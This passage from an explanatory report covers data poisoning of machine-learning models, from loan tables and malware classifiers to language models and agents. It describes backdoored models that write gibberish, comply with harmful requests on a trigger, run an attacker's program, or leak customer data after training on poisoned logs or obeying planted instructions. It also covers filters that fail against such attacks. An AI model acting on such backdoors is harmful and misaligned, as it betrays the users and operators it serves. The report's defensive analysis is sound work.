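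These are the worst groups out of many, which is a fair way to report an attack because a real attacker would also choose which group to target. Some groups are very small, though, so a figure such as 37.5% probably rests on a handful of test records. Knowledge of the victim's model also mattered. When the attacker formed the CIFAR-10 clusters with a different network from the victim's, target damage in most groups was only 15–16 points.

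Fifty false records among 1,000 is a ratio of 0.05, a tenth of the lowest ratio in the study. The ratios differ because the study measures harm by counting flipped answers. In the lender's district, it would take 900 invented defaulters to make default the more common outcome and flip a classifier's answer. A much smaller change can affect a lender that refuses loans at a predicted default risk of 8%. Studies that count flipped answers may therefore understate the risk to models that produce scores, especially where the cut-off is low.

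Jagielski and colleagues also proved a limit on defences. Suppose a training set of n records comes from k separate groups, and the learner decides its answer for each group from that group's records alone. Then some attack using at most n/k false records gives the learner less than an even chance of returning the model it would have learned from clean data. The smallest group has at most n/k records, and if an attacker adds an equal number of contrary ones, the learner cannot tell which half is genuine.

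The theorem covers methods that work group by group, such as nearest-neighbour prediction, and Jagielski and colleagues point to evidence that neural networks behave similarly. But in their experiments, a group's accuracy never fell to zero, even with twice as many false records as true ones. The theorem also assumes that the defender has no outside information. A lender with a few hundred verified loans from the district could tell which half was genuine.

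*Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) studies why some groups are easier to attack than others, and *Fragile Giants* (2024) examines how susceptible different models are.

### Ruining the whole model

An intruder who wants an availability effect has to outweigh the genuine records everywhere. To raise the default rate of the whole loan table from 5% to 9.5%, the intruder would need 50,000 invented defaulters, a thousand times as many as in the district. The file would grow by 5%, and the lender would see the model perform badly for everybody.

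The lender will see this only if it tests the model on records from another source. If it sets aside a tenth of the same delivery for testing, about 5,000 of the invented defaulters will be in the test set, and a model that has learned from the false records will be marked correct for agreeing with them.

*Manipulating Machine Learning* reports the best-known experiments on this kind of attack. Jagielski and colleagues studied linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. They predicted doses of the blood thinner warfarin using a dataset of 5,700 patients, interest rates using one of 887,383 loans from the lending platform Lending Club, and house prices using one of 1,460 sales. For the attacks, they took 1,400 records from each dataset, used a third of them for training, and added enough false records to make up between 4% and 20% of the training set.

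In the worst case, the poisoned model's mean squared error was 155.7 times that of the clean model. The researchers also expressed the medical result as changes in dose. With 20% false records and a Lasso model, the predicted dose changed by at least 139% for half of the patients and by at least 359% for a tenth of them. With 8% false records, or roughly 40 added to the about 470 genuine patients in each training set, the median change was still 75%. No patient received these doses, and a doctor would question many of them.

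The model trained on loan data was harder to damage. A linear formula fitted the data poorly even before the attack, and false records change a model less when the genuine ones are already scattered. This may reassure lenders a little, but the model already made large errors.

The attacker in the main experiments knew the training data and the learning method. Jagielski and colleagues then had the attacker prepare the false records using a substitute dataset, and in most cases the damage was about the same. Deng and colleagues proved that seeing the training data can help an attacker a great deal in particular learning problems. In ordinary regression, though, an intruder who has seen only similar records may do nearly as well as one who has seen the training data.

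*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) cites the warfarin result as an example of an attack that needs no special privileges, though an intruder at the supplier would find it easier to add 20% more records to a file than an outsider would.

*Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger, 2020) followed with an attack that needs less knowledge of the model, and applied it to a medical task. The paper also tested a new defence on 26 datasets and concluded that it worked against both this attack and earlier ones. Later work on less conspicuous false records gives reason to doubt that such defences are enough.

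### Malware classifiers and shared sample feeds

Antivirus companies train classifiers on huge numbers of programs, many of them from shared feeds. Anyone can upload a file to a service such as VirusTotal, where several antivirus engines examine it and their verdicts are used to label it. Security companies then train on the labelled files. The service is thus a data supplier that accepts records from strangers by design, much as the web does for the text that trains language models.

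*Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) examines what an attacker could do through such a feed without controlling the labels. The attacker submits harmless programs that share an unusual combination of features, and the engines correctly label them harmless. A classifier trained on these programs learns to associate the combination with harmless software. This association is a backdoor, which the attacker later triggers by giving malware the same combination of features.

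The main experiments used EMBER, a public dataset with 600,000 labelled Windows programs for training, each described by 2,351 features. The researchers measured detection on malware that the clean model had always caught before they added the trigger. With 6,000 false records (1% of the training set) and a trigger of eight features, the most effective attack cut detection by a standard decision-tree model to under 3%. With 1,500 false records (0.25%), the model still missed more than half of this malware. The model's accuracy on ordinary programs changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on average, so a routine accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor.

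That attacker could set any feature to any value found in harmless programs. Real programs are less flexible, because changing one property often changes another or stops the program from working. When Severi and colleagues limited the attacker to 17 features that they could edit in actual files, the tree model still detected 56% of the marked malware under the strongest attack. It detected 83% under a stealthier version that chose more ordinary-looking combinations. When the researchers ran marked programs in a test environment, all the harmless ones kept their harmless label, but only 61–66% of the malware still behaved maliciously.

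Similar attacks worked on classifiers for PDF files and Android apps. With 1.5% false records, the PDF classifier detected about 21% of the marked malware, and with 2%, the Android classifier detected about 43%. *Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022) extended this research with a selective backdoor, meant to work for only some malware.

These experiments are several years old and do not show that anyone has attacked a commercial product this way. The closest public case is disputed. In August 2015, Reuters reported that two former employees of the Russian security company Kaspersky Lab accused it of trying to mislead its rivals. They said the company inserted malicious-looking code into common harmless files and submitted the altered copies anonymously to VirusTotal, so that competitors' software would flag the harmless originals too. Reuters named Microsoft, AVG and Avast among the alleged targets.

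Kaspersky denied ever running a secret campaign to make competitors' products raise false alarms, and said it had itself been a victim of such manipulation in 2012. The accusers were anonymous, and no public evidence has settled the matter. The alleged scheme also had the opposite aim to the backdoor in the experiments, since it would have made rivals' products block good files rather than let bad ones through.

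Kaspersky openly described a related experiment from 2010. It marked ten harmless files as malicious on VirusTotal, and within a week and a half as many as 14 other companies had flagged them. Severi and colleagues assume that an attacker cannot control the labels because several independent engines produce them. But if engines copy one another, an intruder at one company could influence the labels as well as the files.

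### Filtering out false records

A buyer who suspects false records can remove outliers, records that lie far from the rest, before training. An example is a borrower with an income of $1 billion. This works against extreme values but does little against invented defaulters with ordinary incomes, ages and debts.

Loss-based filtering looks for records that the model fits badly. The method TRIM, which Jagielski and colleagues introduced in the 2018 regression study, works as follows:

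1. Fit a model to a random part of the data.
2. Compute the model's error on every record.
3. Keep a fixed number of records with the smallest errors, and discard the rest for this round.
4. Refit the model to the records kept, and repeat from step 2 until the result stops improving.

Let a be the number of false records divided by the number of genuine ones, with a below 1. If TRIM finds the best possible solution, its mean squared error is guaranteed to be at most 1 + a/(1 − a) times the clean model's training loss on some set containing at least a share 1 − a of the genuine records. For a = 0.2 the factor is 1.25. In practice TRIM may stop at a worse solution. More important for the lender, the guarantee limits only the average error over nearly the whole table, which can stay very low while the predictions for 1,000 borrowers are badly wrong.

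The next table shows how TRIM and several other filters performed in the experiments described so far. Huber regression reduces the weight of large errors, RANSAC fits models to random samples and searches for one consistent with most records, and RONI rejects records that make a trial model worse. SEVER searches for records that shift the model unusually far in one direction. Activation clustering and spectral signatures search for an unusual group in a neural network's internal representation of the records, while an isolation forest searches for records that are easy to separate from the others.

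| Filter | Attack | Result | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIM | Regression, up to 20% false records | Error within 1% of the clean model's | Jagielski and colleagues, 2018 |
| Huber | Regression on house prices | Error 3.28 times that of the poisoned model with no filter | Same |
| RANSAC | Regression on house prices | Some improvement, but error still 4.66 times the clean model's | Same |
| RONI | Regression on house prices | Error 18% higher than with no filter | Same |
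| TRIM | Four groups of faces, false records twice the group's size | Damage fell from 48 points to −2 in one group and rose from 24 to 26 in another | Jagielski and colleagues, 2020 |
| SEVER | The same four groups | Damage fell in all four, but 17–18 points remained | Same |
| Activation clustering | One group of faces | Found every false record but discarded 25.7% of the training set; damage fell only from 22 points to 19 | Same |
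| Spectral signatures | One group of faces | Found 45% of the false records; damage rose from 22 points to 29 | Same |
| Isolation forest | Malware backdoor, conspicuous triggers | Found all 6,000 false records | Severi and colleagues |
| Isolation forest | Malware backdoor, ordinary-looking trigger | Found 204 of 6,000 with one model and 175 with another | Same |

The isolation forest succeeded when Severi and colleagues gave it only the 32 most important features, on the assumption that the defender knew the attacker would use those. When they gave it all the features, it found about 1% of the false records. Even with the 32 features, it also discarded more than 11,000 genuine harmless programs each time.

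TRIM's results are mixed because a loss-based filter discards the records with the largest errors under the model it has just fitted. This works as long as genuine records dominate the fit. Jagielski and colleagues illustrate how it fails otherwise with a group of 20 genuine records and 30 false ones. The model fits the false records, so the genuine ones have the large errors, and TRIM discards them and makes the attack worse. This happened even though the researchers gave TRIM the exact number of false records, which a real buyer would not know.

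The lender's real defaulters also have records that fit the model badly. If 5% of borrowers default, the table holds 50,000 real defaulters, and a model that predicts repayment for most people will make a large error on nearly all of them. A filter that discards the 50 worst-fitting records is therefore unlikely to pick out the 50 invented ones. A filter that discards the worst-fitting 5% could remove most of the defaults and make the model badly underestimate risk, so filtering by loss can do more harm than the attack when the outcome is rare.

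### Attackers who plan for the filter

Most of the results above come from attacks that were not designed to evade filters. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2022) designed attacks to get past them. Adding 3% false records to two text datasets often used to test classifiers raised the error in detecting spam among Enron emails from 3% to 24%, and the error in classifying IMDB film reviews from 12% to 29%.

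These attacks got past filters based on training loss, distance to neighbouring records, and singular-value decomposition, which finds the main directions in which data varies. The false records lay close to one another, so each had neighbours that made it look normal, and each stayed within the filters' limits. Earlier attacks without these precautions failed against the same filters. The results also show that ruining a whole model can take less than 10% of the data, although for the lender even 3% would mean about 31,000 invented borrowers.

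Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, applied a similar idea to models that predict numbers. Their attacker balances damage against the risk of detection, using a weight from 0 to 1, where 1 means that only damage counts. At lower weights the false records move closer to the genuine ones, so each does less harm and is harder to detect. The attacker knows the training data and the type of model but not which filter the defender uses.

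The tests used four datasets: Lending Club loans, heart disease, Boston house prices and the energy use of household appliances. The training sets ranged from 253 to 9,868 records, and false records made up as much as 45% of the data. When the attacker put nearly all the weight on stealth, most filters produced a model with a larger error than one trained on the poisoned data without a filter. Some filters also failed against attacks that were not designed for stealth. These filters helped when false records made up less than about 15% of the data and did harm above that. Neural networks were generally harder to protect than linear models.

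This seems to contradict the 2018 result, in which TRIM kept the error within 1% of the clean model's, but the conditions were different. In 2018 the researchers gave TRIM the correct number of false records, kept these to at most 20% of the data, and used attacks that pushed values towards the edge of the permitted range. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues set the filters to discard 40% of the records, because up to that many could be false. When only 10% are false, such a filter must also discard genuine records amounting to at least 30% of the data. This setting probably caused part of the harm in the newer experiments. A buyer faces the same difficulty, though, because nobody will tell them how many records are false.

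The same researchers propose a filter called BayesClean, which doesn't need that number. It fits a model that also estimates how uncertain each prediction is, and rejects records too far outside the expected range. When false records conflict with genuine ones, the estimated uncertainty grows and the range widens, so the filter is less likely to discard genuine records. BayesClean did about as well as other filters when there were few false records and better than most when they exceeded 20–30%. The tests measured average error over all records, so they don't show whether it would protect a small group such as the lender's district.

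An older method, DUTI, also did well on three of the four datasets, but it had the advantage of a small set of records known to be clean, which the other filters lacked. A lender can get such a set by checking a random sample of loans against the branches' own files. It can then train the model with and without the filter and compare the two versions on the verified loans, separately for each group that matters. It should also look at what the filter removed. If most of the discarded records are defaults, the filter is probably deleting the most important cases for training the model, and the lender would do better to limit each supplier's influence during training.

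## Inserted documents and examples in language models

A language model learns from text instead of a table. One record may be a web page, a question with its answer, or the log of a task, and the text itself contains what the model should learn to write. In the loan file, genuine borrowers from the same district reduced the effect of the intruder's invented ones, but genuine text may not reduce the effect of inserted text, because the intruder can choose a trigger that no genuine text contains.

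Suppose the lender also wants an assistant that answers borrowers' questions and looks up their accounts. It will probably start from a model that another company trained, and so depend on that company's suppliers as well as its own. Outside data can enter at four stages:

| Stage | One record | Usual suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | A web page, book or program file | Web archives, dataset hosts, sites where anyone can post |
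| Instruction tuning | A request with a good answer | Labelling firms, public datasets, other models that write the answers |
| Preference training | Two answers to one request, and a rating of which is better | Raters hired through labelling firms, users |
| Agent training | A log of what an agent saw and did during a task | Data vendors, public repositories, the websites and tools an agent visits |

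In pretraining, the model learns from billions of pages to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The other three stages, together called post-training, use far less data. An agent is a model that takes actions, such as clicking links or running commands, as well as writing text.

Outsiders can corrupt pretraining text without breaking into any system, by posting web pages or tampering with expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots. A supplier break-in probably matters more in post-training, where one firm may provide most of the records. Mercor's experts produce post-training data, and the traces that Cursor shared with Fireworks were agent sessions.

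### The 250-document study

The largest experiment on poisoned pretraining text comes from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They trained every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the most from a fixed computing budget, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text and ran every combination three times.

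A poisoned document consisted of an ordinary excerpt, followed by the trigger (a fixed, unusual string) and then random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

To measure this, the researchers gave the models 300 passages, with and without the trigger, and computed the perplexity of what the models wrote next. If a model assigns probabilities p₁, …, p_T to the T tokens of a text, the perplexity is

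exp(−(1/T)·Σ ln p_t).

A perplexity of 20 means the text is, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Souly and colleagues counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the point at which the text became noticeably worse.

With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100. Models of different sizes learned the backdoor at similar points in training, after processing similar numbers of poisoned documents.

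### Why the count mattered more than the rate

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, the poison rates for the smallest and largest models are:

- 600 million parameters: 420,000 / 12,000,000,000 = 0.0035%
- 13 billion parameters: 420,000 / 260,000,000,000 = 0.00016%

The attack worked equally well even though the rate fell by a factor of about 22. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, 0.1% would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of this length.

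The likely reason is that no clean web page shows the trigger followed by sensible text, so another billion pages hardly weaken the association. Souly and colleagues also note that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset any remaining dilution.

The pattern also held in their smaller experiments. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and added a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. At poison rates from 0.1% to 5%, the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had read rather than on the rate. The researchers needed more examples when they packed many into the same training step, so the number of steps that contain poison may also matter.

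The count also dominated in instruction tuning. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, a language-switching backdoor needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to work more than 80% of the time, whether the whole dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000. In another test, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters learned to comply with harmful requests only when they included the trigger. The researchers fitted this curve to its success rate S, with k poisoned examples in a dataset of n:

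S = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^k).

The dataset's size, n, affects S only through the product 0.86^k · ln n. When n grows from 1,000 to 100,000, ln n grows by a factor of 5/3. To keep S the same, k must rise by ln(5/3)/(−ln 0.86), or about 3.4. On this curve, an attacker needs three or four more examples when the dataset is a hundred times as large. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same results, so the curve describes only the range they tested.

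This makes a small purchase of example conversations more worrying for the lender than its size suggests. If the lender buys 10,000 from a labelling firm, 90 poisoned ones are 0.9% of the delivery, and one worker's hijacked account might produce them in a few days.

### Whether clean data can outnumber poison

Five months before the study appeared, CISA, the NSA, the FBI and foreign partners recommended dilution in a joint information sheet. The copy published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) advises adding non-malicious data to "outnumber" the poisoned samples, so that the model "forgets" them. It suggests doing this with slightly varied copies of existing examples. The advice applies if the poisoned examples are "small in number".

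This advice does not work against a backdoor with a rare trigger. Doubling the clean text did not protect the 600-million or 2-billion-parameter models, and a hundredfold increase barely helped in instruction tuning. Varied copies of clean examples would not help either, because they would not contain the trigger. The condition is also misleading, since 250 documents is a very small number in any pretraining collection.

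The effect of training on many more refusals of harmful requests than poisoned examples remains untested. In the Llama experiment, the researchers always included equal numbers of the two and varied only the amount of harmless material, so their result concerns unrelated clean data. A surplus of refusals might make the backdoor harder to learn, although a buyer who doesn't know the trigger cannot write exact counterexamples.

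The advice is sounder when the poison has no trigger and competes with genuine data. Another 1,000 genuine loans from the lender's district would cut the effect of 50 invented defaulters from 4.5 percentage points to 2.3. A million loans from elsewhere would do little to reduce that effect if the model has learned a separate rule for the district.

Dilution should also help against a general loss of quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of language models that differed only in whether part of the text was corrupted. They measured Δ, the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, and found that it roughly followed

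Δ ≈ C·ε^a,

where ε is the poison rate and C and a are fitted numbers. Halving the rate therefore divides the damage by 2^a. If the training objective changed smoothly with ε around a well-defined optimum, a would generally be 2, and halving the rate would leave a quarter of the damage. Halder and colleagues instead found exponents that were not whole numbers and that changed with model size and training time, so a buyer cannot calculate the benefit in advance. They compared different rates at a fixed amount of text, whereas a buyer who dilutes poison would also be training on more.

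An availability effect in a language model depends on the poison rate, while an integrity effect through a rare trigger depends mostly on the poison count, so a buyer cannot use one threshold for both.

### From gibberish to harmful commands

Gibberish is easy to notice and does little harm. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the 250-document result does not prove that the same amount of poison could make a frontier model leak data. In the policy report *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) take the study to suggest that a few samples can poison language models "of any size". That is a reasonable worry, but the largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, which is much smaller than frontier models.

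Souly and colleagues mostly tested models straight after pretraining, but people usually use models that have also had post-training. They named two open questions: whether poisoning can make agents take harmful actions, and whether its effects survive realistic post-training.

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied both in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models on 100 billion tokens of web text containing up to 0.1% poison, then used only clean post-training data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor made an agent download and run a program from the attacker's server.

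They compared two triggers. One was a rare string that the attacker must place where the agent will read it. The other was an ordinary file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear on that company's computers without the attacker's help. For the more effective kind of poison, the table shows the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 attempts produced the harmful command.

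| Parameters | Ordinary file path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

A single attempt succeeds much less often. If every attempt has the same chance p of success, at least one of 32 succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^32, so 92.7% corresponds to a p of about 8% and 10.5% to about 0.35%. The true average rates per attempt can be higher because some prompts work better than others. A rate of 8% may be enough for an attacker, since a deployed agent encounters the same kind of file path many times.

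On shell tasks without a trigger, the poisoned agents produced the harmful command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and their scores on ordinary tests matched those of clean agents. The more effective poison consisted of ordinary-looking documents, such as notes on software changes, that described the command as routine. A filter that searches web text for imitation chat transcripts would have missed them.

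At the highest rate, the poison totaled 100 million tokens, about 240 times as much as in the 250-document study. At the lowest rate, 0.0005%, it totaled 500,000 tokens, close to the earlier study's 420,000, and the 4-billion-parameter agent still sometimes ran the command. It may therefore not take far more poison to make a model carry out a harmful action than to make it produce gibberish, but Hu and colleagues showed only that the attack sometimes works at that amount. Their largest model is also very small by current standards.

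Larger models were more vulnerable in that experiment. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found the opposite for poison without a trigger. The poison consisted of invented public discussions that favoured one of two competing names. With 0.1% poison, a model with 65 million parameters preferred the favoured name 18.6 percentage points more often than a clean one. Instruction tuning reduced this to 7.4 points, about 40% of the original effect. In models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters, less than 15% remained. A possible explanation, which neither experiment tested, is that post-training may contain text that competes with a general preference but never mentions a hidden trigger.

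Banerjee and Aarne describe a reported case outside the laboratory, in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories and DeepSeek's R1 model, after training on it, let users bypass its safety rules in 2025. The article they cite lists Pliny as a co-author. Nobody broke into a supplier. The published account makes it hard to rule out that the model would have complied with the same requests without the planted text.

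### Medical misinformation without a trigger

False statements can do harm without any trigger. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Nature Medicine, 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues replaced part of a standard pretraining collection with invented medical articles. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on the altered collection. Clinicians then judged whether the models' answers could harm a patient, without knowing which model had written each one.

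When misinformation about vaccines replaced 1 million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8%. This took about 2,000 articles, which another language model wrote for around $5. That is eight times as many documents as in the 250-document study, for a much weaker effect. But any user who asked about vaccines could encounter the effect, without the trigger that a backdoor needs. Genuine articles on vaccines also dilute the influence of the false ones, so it is probably more useful to measure the false articles as a share of the text on vaccines than as a share of all the training data, as with the lender's district.

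The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the standard tests for medical language models. Most of these tests use multiple-choice or short-answer questions from all of medicine, so few questions cover the poisoned topic. A model can also choose the right option on a test and still give a dangerous answer to a patient's open question.

The researchers also built a check that uses a knowledge graph, a database of accepted relations such as "this drug treats that disease". It works in three steps:

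1. Find the medical terms in the model's answer and the relations the answer states between them.
2. Look for each relation in the graph.
3. Flag the answer if the graph does not support one of them.

The check caught 91.9% of the harmful passages, and its F1 score was 85.7%. F1 is the harmonic mean of that detection rate and the share of flagged passages that were harmful, so about 80% of flagged passages must have been harmful and about one alarm in five was false. The method screens a model's output, not its training text, so it limits harm after poisoning but does not prevent the poisoning. It also needs a large, trusted graph of the field. Medicine has such graphs, but the lender would have trouble finding one for lending advice. Even in medicine, a new finding could set off a false alarm until someone added it to the graph.

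### Poisoned preference ratings

Preference training gives an intruder a less direct way to corrupt a language model. In the original method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters choose the better of two answers. A second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, tested what a dishonest rater could do. Their poisoned comparisons included a trigger and rated the harmful answer as the better one. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons was enough to reduce the reward model's accuracy at recognising the harmful answer from 75% to 44% when the trigger was present. For the backdoor to reach the finished language model, the attacker had to poison about 5% of the comparisons, in models of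 up to 13 billion parameters. The difference is probably because a rater can influence which answers earn a high score but cannot write the model's answers.

Five percent of 100,000 comparisons is 5,000. One rater would struggle to produce that many unnoticed, but an intruder with write access at the labelling firm could do it with a short program.

Later studies found that attacks with milder aims can succeed with less poisoned data. In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), Baumgärtner and colleagues poisoned 1–5% of the preference data to make models mention a chosen subject favourably. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) compared many models and found that larger ones were not reliably safer. Its tests included direct preference optimisation, a newer method that trains the language model on preference comparisons without a reward model. Rando and Tramèr's 5% figure may not apply to that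 method, because the reward model was part of what made their attack hard.

These studies measured poisoned data as a percentage of the dataset. Souly and colleagues observe that earlier research on post-training did not vary the mixture of clean and poisoned data, so it does not show whether 5% would still be necessary in a preference dataset ten times as large.

### Recorded agent sessions

Developers often train agents on logs of successful sessions because having people demonstrate tasks is slow and expensive. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) studied how an attacker could corrupt such logs. They used two standard test settings, one where an agent uses software tools to handle a shop's customer service and one where an agent browses websites. In both, the backdoor made the agent send private information, such as a customer's details or the user's goal, to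 an outside server.

In direct poisoning, the attacker acts as a data provider and supplies sessions that contain a trigger followed by the harmful action. An intruder at a session vendor would be in the same position. The amounts were again small:

| Setting | Genuine examples | Poisoned examples | Triggered tasks in which the agent leaked data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 4,000 | 40 | 0% |
| Shop | 4,000 | 80 | 1% |
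| Shop | 4,000 | 100 | 97% |
| Websites | 45,000 | 225 | Just above 0% |
| Websites | 45,000 | 454 | 99% |

Given the jump between 80 and 100 examples, a buyer should be cautious about treating any amount as safe. With 200 poisoned examples, shop agents with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters all leaked data in more than 99% of triggered tasks, compared with 47% for a 3-billion-parameter agent. The poisoned agents completed about as many tasks as agents trained on clean sessions, so the usual measure of quality did not reveal the poisoning.

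An attack that interferes with the task is easier to notice. When the researchers tried to make the web agent visit the attacker's website rather than leak data, it did so in 69% of cases but finished only 5% of its tasks.

The action in these experiments would do real harm, unlike gibberish, but the shops and websites were simulated and the agents were fairly weak. Even the largest shop agent completed only about half of its tasks. At a 5% poison rate, a meaningful trigger phrase worked in 98.2% of the web tasks, while a random-looking string of similar length worked in 8.4%.

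In poisoning through the collection environment, the attacker never touches the dataset:

1. The developer sends a capable "teacher" agent to websites or gives it tools, and records its sessions.
2. A page or a tool's reply contains an instruction that the attacker planted, perhaps in a part of the page that people cannot see.
3. The teacher sometimes obeys, and the log records the harmful action as part of a successful session.
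4. The developer trains a smaller "student" agent on the logs.

In the web setting, two more models checked the sessions for quality between the third and fourth steps, but 1,242 poisoned examples got through, 2.3% of about 54,000. In the shop setting, the attacker controlled one tool, and 200 of 4,000 examples were poisoned. When the trained student models encountered the same planted instruction, they leaked data in 92% of the web tasks and in every shop task.

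Part of that success is ordinary prompt injection, tricking an agent with instructions hidden in what it reads. Before training on the logs, the students obeyed the instruction in 41% of the web tasks and 17% of the shop tasks. Training on the poisoned logs added 51 and 83 percentage points. When a developer collects sessions this way, every website and tool the teacher uses becomes a data supplier, usually one with no contract.

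Boisvert and colleagues then screened the training data with four guardrail models, which are built to recognise unsafe content. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of poisoned examples that the guardrail flagged, and the second is the share of genuine examples it flagged by mistake.

| Guardrail | Direct, websites | Direct, shop | Environment, websites | Environment, shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
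| Granite Guardian | 0.1% / 0.1% | 0% / 0.9% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 3.2% / 0.6% | 4.3% / 6.3% | 69.3% / 0% | 9.7% / 6.5% |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.0% / 0.8% | 0% / 0.2% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.5% / 9.3% | 7.8% / 51.8% | 6.6% / 6.0% | 20.8% / 50.3% |

GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged half of the genuine shop examples because they contain addresses and card numbers, as the lender's conversations would. AprielGuard flagged 3.2% of the poisoned examples and 0.6% of the genuine ones. Because genuine examples are far more numerous, most of its flags would be false alarms. With 454 poisoned examples among 45,000 genuine ones, it would flag about 14 poisoned and 280 genuine.

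AprielGuard did well only on web sessions with a planted instruction, which is visible text that tells the agent to misbehave. Filtering with it would still leave about 380 of the 1,242 poisoned examples, which Boisvert and colleagues consider enough for a realistic attack. That is plausible, since the attack barely worked with 225 examples and worked almost every time with 454, but they did not train a model on the filtered data.

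These guardrails screen for generally unsafe content, but a buyer can apply narrower rules. The lender, for example, could reject any session in which an agent sends data to an address outside an approved list. That rule would have caught the leaks in these experiments, though it would miss an agent that changes an account's permissions or emails the data through an approved service.

### Poison that a content filter cannot see

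The guardrails had no information about the attack. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) gave the defender much more help in *Phantom Transfer*, but content filters still failed.

Researchers gave a "teacher" model a hidden instruction to love a particular subject, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and asked it to answer everyday requests briefly. They then deleted every answer that mentioned the subject or showed detectable fondness for it. The remaining data looked like a dataset for teaching short answers. In one record, the request is to convert 15 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit, and the answer is "59°".

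Student models trained on these records nevertheless picked up the preference. The researchers asked each student 50 versions of "Name your favourite…" and counted how often it named the subject. Students trained on clean short answers almost never did. The effect also passed between unrelated models, for example from Google's Gemma 3 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Earlier research on such hidden transfer, known as subliminal learning, had found that it largely failed between different models.

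The strongest filter was another language model given a full description of the attack, including the subject. It flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned records and a similar share of clean ones. The researchers also had a model reword every answer. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini then named the subject.

| Subject | 10% of records removed at random | Informed filter | Every answer reworded |
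|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| Ronald Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% |

Rewording cut the effect by half or more for three of the four subjects, so Draganov and colleagues understate its benefit when they call the reductions marginal. It did not remove the effect, though, and the figure for the fourth, the United Kingdom, rose. Activation clustering, spectral signatures and the isolation forest, which had mixed results on tables and images, also left a strong preference here. Even a classifier trained on real samples of the poison stopped only the attack involving Stalin.

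Content filters still help buyers stop careless attackers. The same researchers showed that, in an older dataset, a language model acting as a filter found every record containing an odd trigger word, and so did a word-frequency check. However, a clean result does not prove that the data is sound.

*Phantom Transfer* also shows the limits of counting poisoned records, because success depended on the poison rate. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 records worked as well as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000. Outnumbering the poison with clean records would help here, because every clean answer weakens a faint, general tendency. All the records were poisoned in the main experiments, and half were in a version with a trigger. An outsider could hardly achieve such rates. The planted preferences were harmless, and the researchers did not test whether the method could plant a dangerous skill or action, whether it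 works with long answers, or whether human reviewers would notice a pattern.

An intruder at a supplier could corrupt 100% of the records more easily than those figures suggest. Many instruction datasets now contain answers written by a model, and an intruder who adds one hidden instruction to that model affects every record it writes afterwards. The supplier's change log would show no edits. Buyers should therefore ask for the exact model and instructions behind each delivery, and for a log of who could change them.

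## Deleted records and withdrawn datasets

An intruder can also change a model by deleting genuine records. Selective deletion usually affects integrity, because the remaining file looks complete but misrepresents some group. Wholesale deletion affects availability, because it removes so much data that training stops or the model has too little to learn from.

Which records are deleted can matter far more than how many. If an intruder deleted a random half of the lender's 1,000,000 records, the district would keep about 500 of its 1,000, and its default rate would still be about 5%. Chance variation in that rate would grow only from 0.7 to about 1 percentage point. An intruder who chooses which records to delete can do more damage by deleting just 40.

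### Forty missing defaulters

Fifty of the district's 1,000 borrowers defaulted. If the intruder deletes 40 of those 50, 10 defaulters remain among 960 records, and the default rate falls from 5% to about 1%. In general, removing m records that all have the value v from n records with mean μ moves the mean by

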